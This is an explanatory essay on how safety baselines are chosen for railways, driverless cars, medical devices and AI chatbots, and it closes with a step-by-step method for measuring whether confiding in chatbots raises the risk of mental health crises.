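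European railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A 2017 French decree applies it, under the name GAME, to metros, trams and similar public transport. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the government agency that oversees these systems, explains how to comply.

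"Overall" means that engineers can offset a weaker safety feature with a stronger one elsewhere. But STRMTG does not let them offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian. They also cannot count the lives saved when travelers switch from road to rail. Driving is so much more dangerous that counting those lives would allow each new rail system to be less safe than the last.

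The decree also requires engineers to take account of improvements in good practice, so the baseline gets stricter over time. But a baseline can become more lenient when AI companies measure added risk against their rivals' latest models.

GAMAB works only if the existing system is acceptable. Van Veen (2014) notes in *Is it safe enough?* that European rail rules start from the premise that the current situation is safe. This is reasonable for railways, where serious accidents are rare, but much less so for mental health care if the existing system is months on a waiting list, because a chatbot could match that without being much good.

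Trade-offs are also harder to judge for general-purpose AI than for trams. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers' safety frameworks rarely explain how to combine different risks into one judgment. A model might reduce fraud but make manipulation easier, and there is no common unit for weighing the benefit against the harm.

### A limit tied to natural mortality

Another railway principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), needs no existing system for comparison. Its baseline is the death rate at the age when people are least likely to die, which is about ten. One technical system may add at most a twentieth of that rate to anyone's yearly risk, since people are exposed to several systems at once:

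limit = lowest death rate at any age ÷ 20

*A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) gives the resulting limit for Swiss rail passengers as 10 deaths per million people a year. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) derives a limit of 2.5 per million from more recent death rates. The formula stayed the same, but the limit became four times as strict because fewer children die than in the 1980s.

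GAMAB and MEM can lead to opposite conclusions about driverless cars. Junietz and colleagues cite about 100 road deaths per million people a year. If driverless cars replaced all human driving and halved that to 50, they would satisfy GAMAB, but the death rate would still be 20 times the MEM limit. The rate for human driving is 40 times the limit, so a government that applied MEM only to driverless cars would keep the more dangerous option.

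MEM can be too lenient for products with very many users. A chatbot with 1.2 billion users could cause 3,000 deaths a year and stay within the limit of 2.5 per million. If those deaths were suicides, the users' suicide rate would be only about 2.5% above the worldwide rate, a difference researchers would struggle to detect. A standard that limits each person's risk should therefore also include a separate limit on total deaths.

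### The careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Driverless cars should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be better "than it would otherwise be".

A careful driver is a stricter baseline than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers account for 10% of miles and crash 13 times per million miles, while everyone else crashes 3 times. The average is then 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × 3 = 4 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashes 3.5 times per million miles would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a careful one.

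The Department for Transport's consultation on the draft principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars need only be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that inventing one would delay the cars and their safety benefits. It also wants to match international rules. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) report in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that UN and EU regulations already define unreasonable risk by comparison with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle".

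The draft describes careful driving in terms of behaviors, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early trials will be too small to test one. That reasoning is clearly right for deaths. Britain has about one road death per 192 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive roughly 576 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. Injury crashes are more common, so a target for those could be tested much sooner after launch.

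The department expects cars that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as those drivers. That is plausible for ordinary situations, but an examiner can't observe failures that occur once in millions of miles. The government will have to check the assumption against crash records, and the Act requires it to report on the fleet's performance every year.

The Act's second aim compares safety across the whole road network with what it would have been without driverless cars. Driverless cars could fail this test even if each drove carefully, if cheap rides drew enough people off trains. Under the French rule, engineers must ignore such switching, while the British wording seems to require counting it. The British baseline also changes over time. The government wants to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If human drivers achieved that without driverless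 cars, a car only 50% safer than they are today would make the roads more dangerous than they would otherwise be.

### Equivalence to a device already on sale

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often get clearance by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of federal law. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the maker must show the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA often clears devices this way without a clinical trial.

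The FDA may have cleared the predicate by the same route, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device sold before 1976, when the modern rules began. A company can show that its device is about as good as the predicate even if nobody has shown that the original device in the chain was good. Small losses of safety can also build up along the chain, as they can when AI developers compare each model with the one before. The French decree guards against this better because it requires engineers to consider current good practice as well as the older system.

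The route also requires a suitable predicate. The maker of a new kind of therapy chatbot may find none, and then has to apply by another route and provide evidence about the chatbot itself.

### A decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken"

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to make people take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, even if it did not intend the harm.

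Tappin notes that neither the Act nor the accompanying guidelines seem to define "otherwise". It could mean without any AI, with a different version of the same AI, or with whatever other information and company the person would have had. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who ask a deceptive chatbot about an investment make a ruinous one. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| What people would otherwise have used | Ruinous investments per 100 people | Difference made by the chatbot |
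|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 5 | 25 more |
| The same chatbot without the deceptive technique | 12 | 18 more |
| A pushy human salesperson | 35 | 5 fewer |

Under the last baseline, the company could argue that its chatbot protected people. The second baseline seems to fit the ban best, because the ban is on certain techniques, and removing only the technique isolates its effect. That baseline would also stop a company from excusing deception by pointing to equally deceptive salespeople.

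Even then, a court might not be able to tell whether the technique changed a particular customer's decision. Tappin knew of no major enforcement case as of mid-2026, so companies have little guidance on which comparison regulators will use.

### The case for asking more than the average human

One reason to hold AI to a stricter standard is that every copy of a system can fail at once, while human drivers rarely make the same mistake on the same day. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the examples of a defective software update and a power cut that disables traffic lights.

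Suppose human drivers in a region have 100 serious crashes a year. Driverless cars would normally have 50, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that causes 5,000 more. The long-run average is 50 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 100, the same as for human drivers. Yet there is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without a faulty update, and the cars would then look twice as safe as human drivers. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a fleet with shared software than for the same number of independent drivers. But shared software also lets a company fix a mistake in every car at once.

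Many people also think one large disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Bianco and colleagues describe how signaling engineers at Swiss Federal Railways multiply the harm of an accident by 0.8 times the square root of its severity. One accident with 100 deaths then counts ten times as much as 100 accidents with one death each. They acknowledge that this weighting is controversial.

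Lack of consent is a reason to demand more of both human drivers and machines, but it cannot by itself justify a stricter rule for machines. According to Junietz and colleagues, people accept almost unlimited risk in activities they choose and enjoy, such as climbing. They accept about 10 deaths per million people a year at work, and about a tenth of that for risks they have not chosen. A robotaxi passenger chooses the ride, but a pedestrian crossing the road has not agreed to the risk from robotaxis or from drunk drivers.

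Responsibility is also less clear when no person is driving. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, but cause all the remaining deaths by rolling through stop signs. A human driver who killed someone that way could be sued for negligence, and a good average safety record would be no defense. They argue that companies should have the same duty. A rule about who is responsible for each crash would fix this problem, while a stricter limit on the crash rate would not. Under the British draft, a regulated body must ensure that each authorized vehicle complies with the principles.

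The standard also depends on whether people see a driverless car as a driver or as equipment. Under the European rail rules that van Veen describes, engineers need not reduce a risk further if a technical failure that could cause a catastrophe happens no more than once per billion operating hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 1.5 million hours. The equipment standard is therefore more than 600 times as strict, though the comparison is loose because drivers do not cause every fatal crash they are in. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2025* (2025) previews a similarly demanding proposal for cars, with a target of effectively no incidents across a whole fleet.

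Finally, a comparison with average drivers can give the software credit for other equipment. Suppose typical cars have 10 crashes over some distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 7, and the same new cars have 9 when a computer drives. The computer-driven cars crash less than typical cars but more than the same new cars with human drivers. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". German carmakers favor a standard called positive risk balance. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a version of it that avoids this problem by using a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver as the baseline.

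### When the total falls but one group's risk doubles

A lower total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In an invented example, a city of a million people has 100 road deaths a year and can choose between two designs of driverless car. One of them, Design B, brakes earlier near cyclists, which causes more rear-end collisions.

| Group | People | Deaths now | Deaths with design A | Deaths with design B |
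|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who travel by car | 900,000 | 90 | 45 | 60 |
| People who cycle | 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | 65 | 70 |

With design A, total deaths fall by 35%, but a cyclist's risk doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000. GAMAB in its simplest form would allow design A. Design B leaves cyclists no worse off, but five more people die each year than with design A.

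Someone who counts every death equally will choose A. The argument for B is that cyclists would bear extra risk for a benefit that goes entirely to people in cars. A 2020 European Commission report that Koopman and Widen cite supports B by recommending that no category of road user face more risk than before. The British draft is less strict and calls only for cars to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. Doubling the risk for cyclists would presumably break that rule, but it is unclear whether a 5% rise would.

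The Swiss railway engineers combine the two approaches. They first set a limit on the risk to any individual, whatever the cost. Below that limit, they compare the cost of each further safety measure with the harm it prevents. If the city set a limit of 15 deaths per 100,000 for every group, it would reject design A but could still accept a design that slightly raised the risk to cyclists and saved many other people. This seems better than looking only at the total or forbidding any increase in risk, though someone still has to choose the limit.

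### What a stricter standard can cost

The main reply to all these arguments is that holding machines to a very strict standard leaves people with a worse alternative. After IIHS published its findings on Waymo in July 2026, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, said that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 Americans a year. GHSA's statement, *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), concludes that "progress, not perfection, must be the standard".

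Streetsblog responded to the same findings a day later, calling "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Its article cites an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, and recommends investing in public transport instead. Both organizations regard human drivers' safety record as terrible, but GHSA concludes that almost any improvement on it is worth having, while Streetsblog concludes that beating it proves little.

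GHSA and Streetsblog disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. The human driver is the relevant baseline for a regulator deciding whether a robotaxi may replace a taxi, and GHSA's argument is strong in that case. A city deciding how to spend its transport budget has buses and trains as real alternatives, so Streetsblog is right to include them. GHSA's argument is weaker against the rules described here, since none of the standards for drivers requires perfection. Nolte and colleagues do warn, though, that a law based on the complete absence of risk could keep driverless cars off the road.

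Even a moderate standard can lead to more deaths if it delays the launch of safer cars. Suppose driverless cars could do a tenth of American driving and cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers. They would save about 360 lives a year. If a regulator insisted on 50% fewer deaths and this postponed the launch by three years, about 1,080 people would die whom the earlier cars would have saved. After that, the better cars would save 1,800 lives a year.

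Whether the delay was worth it depends on what the company would have done without the stricter rule. If it would never have improved on 10%, the rule saves an extra 1,440 lives a year and makes up for the delay in nine months. If the cars would have reached 50% within three years anyway, perhaps sooner because they were learning on real roads, the delay achieved nothing.

Aviation history gives some support to launching early. Junietz and colleagues report that each new generation of airliners started with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the planes already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. They argue that requiring proof of safety beforehand would have blocked this progress. Koopman and Widen object to applying this reasoning to roads, because today's road users would bear the extra risk so that future ones could benefit.

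The argument from delay is also weaker once a company has a good record. Waymo's cars would already meet a rule requiring 50% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers have. Such a rule would delay only companies whose cars don't meet it or that don't publish enough data to show whether they do. Even Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to pass a similar test for deaths.

### How safe people want machines to be

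Surveys suggest that many people want much more than a small improvement. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers (75% to 80% less risk), but would broadly accept them only at about a hundred times as safe (99% less risk). Waymo's record on police-reportable and injury crashes makes it roughly three to six times as safe as human drivers. Whether it meets the lower standard depends on which crashes count, but it is far from meeting the higher one.

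The 2018 study came before most people could ride in a driverless car. More recent British research found less demanding attitudes. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, participants moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and were more positive when they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favored that standard and 39% opposed it, but people who answer consultations are not a random sample. However, a DG Cities report cited by the department found that setting the standard above careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support.

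These studies asked different people different questions, so they don't show that attitudes have softened since 2018. The level of risk people say they would tolerate can also change quickly after a crash. Junietz and colleagues warn that a fatal accident in the first days of a service could turn the public against cars whose overall risk is acceptable, even if the accident was bad luck.

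## Setting and reporting a baseline step by step

Safety standards for trains, cars and medical devices set a baseline in advance. Nobody has set one for the claim that chatbots raise the risk of a mental health crisis among people who confide in them, so whoever tests it has to choose a baseline and explain the choice. This takes six steps: name the decision, define the outcome and population, find out what chatbot use replaces, choose a main baseline and at least two others, set the smallest difference that matters, and publish all the results side by side.

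### The decision, the outcome and the population

Suppose a health agency is deciding whether to advise adults against confiding in chatbots. The advice would cover every chatbot, so the agency needs to know how they would fare without any chatbot.

The agency could define a crisis as an emergency visit, a hospital admission or self-harm that needs treatment, and count crises per 10,000 users a month. Health records contain most of these events. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* recommends linking such records to conversations that users donate, because text alone is a poor guide to someone's mental state. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The agency could also track lost sleep and social withdrawal, which are less serious but probably much more common.

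Whoever sets the baseline also has to decide whether to count a crisis that happens ten days after the last conversation. Langan and colleagues' checklist for drug studies requires researchers to state and justify the period during which they consider someone exposed.

"People who confide in them" needs a definition too, because a study of weekly users and a study of heavy users could reach different conclusions about the same claim. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,805 American adults under 50, conducted in October 2025. About 35% used AI for mental health concerns at least once a week, but only 5.5% were heavy users, such as daily users. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) describes a University of Oxford survey of 24,132 students in England, of whom 2.7% had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support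 in the past year.

### What people say they would use instead

The survey question closest to the agency's is in Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*. In September 2025, the polling company asked 353 people who had used AI for emotional support whether they would have someone else to talk to if they could no longer use a chatbot. About 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% routinely saw a professional, and 17% had nobody. The other 8% said they didn't use a chatbot for mental health.

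People who have someone to talk to don't always confide in them. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support. The most common reason for using it, chosen by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. Some of these people would probably have told nobody, even if they had friends they could talk to.

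Other surveys measure replacement directly. In early 2026, 46% of Britons aged 16 to 24 said they had used AI instead of reaching out to a real person about their mental health, according to BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health*. For 31% it had replaced talking to a friend, and for 20% speaking to a therapist. BACP is a professional body for counsellors, who have an interest in the answer. The figures count anyone who has ever done this, so they don't show what share of AI conversations replaced one with a friend.

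Among the AI users in Ueda's survey who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% said they now went less often, 14% said they went more often and 57% reported no change. Half of the heavy users said they went less often, but the survey had only 83 heavy users. Someone who finished therapy in the spring and started using a chatbot in the summer could truthfully answer "less often" even if the chatbot had not replaced any therapy. Among people currently in counselling, 26% reported going more often and 16% less often.

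A better question specifies what people would have done without the AI advice. One example, in West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, asks whether AI advice had led people not to see a provider "you otherwise would have seen". *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that 14% of recent users of AI for health information answered yes in late 2025. This question covers all health care and asks only about visits people skipped. A matching question would ask about visits people made only because of AI advice. The health research organization KFF (2026) found that 42% of those who had used AI for mental health information followed up with a professional, but some would have gone anyway.

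Many users also get other help. Of the English students who used chatbots for support, 92% had also received other support in the past year, and 46% had used formal health or social care services. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), the odds of using a chatbot were nearly twice as high among young people who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health. This may be because more distressed people use both. If someone keeps seeing a therapist and talks to a chatbot between sessions, the baseline is the same therapy plus whatever they would otherwise do between sessions.

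The activities a chatbot displaces can also change over time, so a survey of new users would miss any later displacement. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes people in romantic relationships with AI companions who spent more and more time with the companions, at the expense of friends and offline activities.

### Measuring displacement

Surveys like these depend on memory or on guesses about what people would have done. Tappin lists several other methods researchers developed to study what social media replaces.

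In a time-use diary, people record what they did during each part of the day. Researchers can then compare how people spent their time, online and offline, on days with and without a chatbot conversation. But a bad day could lead someone both to open a chatbot and to cancel dinner with a friend, and the diary would make it look as if the chatbot had replaced the dinner.

Researchers can instead send short questions to people's phones several times a day. Someone who has just finished a conversation could say what they would have done if the chatbot had been unavailable. This relies less on memory, but the answer is still a guess, and frequent questions may change people's habits.

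Browsing data record what people did online. Tappin cites evidence that people click through to source websites less often when an AI summary appears. Such data could also show whether people who start using a chatbot visit support forums less, but not whether someone decided against making a phone call.

The most direct method is to pay a randomly chosen group to stop using a product, then observe what they do instead. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users about $100 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. The users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, rather than simply moving to other social media. People who stop using chatbots may also replace them with a mixture of activities that few people would predict.

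In the Facebook experiment, people continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended, so researchers can't assume that behavior returns to normal when participants are free to start again. The experiment also included only people willing to stop for the sum offered. People who depend most on a chatbot might refuse such an offer, and they may be the users the agency is most worried about. The agency would also need to make sure that participants who gave up a chatbot could get other help in a crisis.

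An experiment with 1,000 people in each group could give a good estimate of what chatbots displace, but not of their effect on crises. At a rate of 30 crises per 10,000 people a month, each group would have only about three a month.

### Averaging a mixed alternative

Once researchers know what people would have used instead, they can combine the alternatives into one baseline:

effect = r(AI) − Σ sⱼ × rⱼ

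Here r(AI) is the crisis rate among chatbot users, sⱼ is the share of them who would have chosen alternative j, and rⱼ is the crisis rate under that alternative. The shares must add up to 100%.

In this invented example, chatbot users have 30 crises per 10,000 users each month. Without the chatbot, some users would have had no help and others would have turned to a friend. The two mixes differ only in the sizes of these two groups.

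| Alternative | Crises per 10,000 a month | Share in mix A | Contribution | Share in mix B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 50% | 20.0 | 30% | 12.0 |
| A friend | 20 | 30% | 6.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| A counsellor | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| A web search | 35 | 10% | 3.5 | 10% | 3.5 |
| Average | | | 30.5 | | 26.5 |

The chatbot looks better than the baseline by 0.5 crises per 10,000 with mix A, and worse by 3.5 with mix B. Each percentage point that moves from "no help" to "a friend" lowers the baseline by 0.2, so a shift of 2.5 points would erase the chatbot's advantage in mix A. Verasight's margin of error is 6.8 points, so a survey of that size is too imprecise to determine whether the chatbot does better than the baseline.

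The formula can also use Verasight's answers, excluding the 8% who didn't use a chatbot for mental health. If everyone else would have turned to the help they said they had, the baseline would be about 21.5, and the chatbot would look worse by 8.5. But the difference would disappear if about three-quarters of those with friends and family would have kept their troubles to themselves instead. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot replaced the professionals some users routinely see. If those users are excluded, the baseline rises to 25, and the gap falls to 5 if the remaining users' crisis rate is still 30.

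### When the alternatives attract different people

The formula is exact if each rate is the one those particular users would have had. Researchers can't observe those rates, so they usually substitute rates from people who actually confided in a friend or saw a counsellor. This assumes that people who choose different alternatives have the same underlying risk.

Suppose the rate of 20 for confiding in a friend comes from people with many close friends. Chatbot users who would otherwise have confided in a friend may be more isolated, and their rate might be 30 even after doing so. The average for mix B then rises from 26.5 to 31.5, and the chatbot looks better than that average instead of worse.

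The error can also favor the chatbot. The rate of 40 for no help might come from people who badly needed help and could not get it. If many chatbot users would have gone without help because they were only mildly upset, their rate without help might be 30. The average for mix A then falls from 30.5 to 25.5, and the chatbot looks worse than that average by 4.5.

There is some evidence that risk is uneven among chatbot users. In Ueda's survey, people with suicidal thoughts had more than twice the odds of being heavy users. Varadarajan and colleagues found that participants who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as the others, but more harmful behavior by chatbots and more reliance on them. These are users' own accounts, and people in distress may remember conversations differently, but these findings are still a good reason to calculate the effect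 separately for users at high risk.

For example, the small overall benefit in mix A could arise if the chatbot adds 40 crises per 10,000 among the 10% of users at highest risk and prevents 5 per 10,000 among the rest (0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 5 = −0.5). The agency might then warn only the high-risk group.

Researchers can reduce the problem by adjusting for earlier distress or using an active comparator. They can avoid it by randomly assigning people to stop, but an experiment large enough to count crises would be very expensive.

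### Other baselines and the smallest difference that matters

The agency's main baseline should be the mix of things people would do if they didn't use chatbots, since they would go back to those things if advised to avoid chatbots. "No help" is a useful second baseline because it applies to users who have nobody else. Help from a counsellor is a useful third because the agency might be able to pay for more counsellors.

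Before seeing any results, the agency should decide how large a difference would change its advice, because someone who sets the threshold afterwards can put it just above or below the result. The agency might choose 2 extra crises per 10,000 users a month, or 200 a month among a million users. A smaller increase might not justify advising people against something many find helpful.

The threshold also determines how large the study must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 28 crises per 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1.1 million person-months in each group, or roughly 95,000 people followed for a year. Detecting a difference of 0.5, as in mix A, would take about 19 million person-months per group. A study can rule out an important increase only if its whole 95% interval lies below 2 extra crises per 10,000.

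### Publishing the results side by side

The agency could publish its results like this, using the invented rates:

| Baseline | Crises per 10,000 a month | Rate ratio for the chatbot | Risk difference per 10,000 | Compared with the threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix A | 30.5 | 0.98 | 0.5 fewer | No important difference |
| Mix B | 26.5 | 1.13 | 3.5 more | Important increase |
| No help | 40 | 0.75 | 10 fewer | Important decrease |
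| A friend | 20 | 1.5 | 10 more | Important increase |
| A counsellor | 10 | 3 | 20 more | Important increase |
| A web search | 35 | 0.86 | 5 fewer | Important decrease |

A real table would include a confidence interval for every figure. Here, whether the agency should issue a general warning depends on which mix, A or B, is closer to the truth. The next study should therefore measure displacement more precisely rather than test more chatbots against no help, which would not resolve the question.

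### How people can pick a baseline to suit a conclusion

A critic could use the row for counsellors to claim that chatbots triple the risk of a crisis, while a vendor could use the row for no help to claim that chatbots cut the risk by a quarter. Both figures would be correct, but neither would describe what happens to most users.

The choice of survey can have the same effect. A critic who wants a low baseline would cite BACP's finding that almost half of young people have used AI instead of a person, which suggests that chatbots mostly replace human contact. A vendor would prefer Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*, in which 24% of users gave long waiting times as a reason for using chatbots. The charity also reports that 20% of users said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential crisis. A vendor might present that as a measured benefit,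 but users can't know whether the crisis would have happened without the chatbot.

A similar choice of baseline arises with political persuasion. According to Tappin, recent chatbots are much more persuasive than no message at all and somewhat more persuasive than a written one, but the evidence is mixed on whether they are more persuasive than a video ad. Someone who wants to alarm readers would use the comparison with no message, while a company playing down the risk would use the comparison with a video ad.

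People can also adjust the population and the time window. A vendor might start counting a month after users sign up, when those who fared badly have already left. A critic might count every crisis in anyone who has ever opened a chatbot. Researchers can bias a baseline unintentionally, because they often use whatever comparison group is easiest to recruit. Readers can check for bias by asking whether the writer would have accepted the same baseline if it had led to the opposite result.

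Publishing the choices before collecting data makes them harder to adjust. Langan and colleagues' checklist also asks researchers to explain how they handled people with more than one relevant exposure, which for chatbots would include those who also see a therapist. It suggests translating relative risks into absolute ones over a meaningful period. A report on a chatbot's harms should state:

- the decision it is meant to inform, and who will make it
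- the outcome, the time window, the population and the chatbot version
- the main baseline and the others, with reasons and the date of the choice
- the share of users who would have chosen each alternative, with the exact survey question or other method behind it
- whose crisis rates stand for each alternative, and how those people's risk compares with the users'
- how researchers classified people who use a chatbot alongside other help
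- the smallest difference that matters, and whether the study could detect it
- the rate ratio, the risk difference and their intervals under every baseline, with separate results for users at high risk
- who paid for the work
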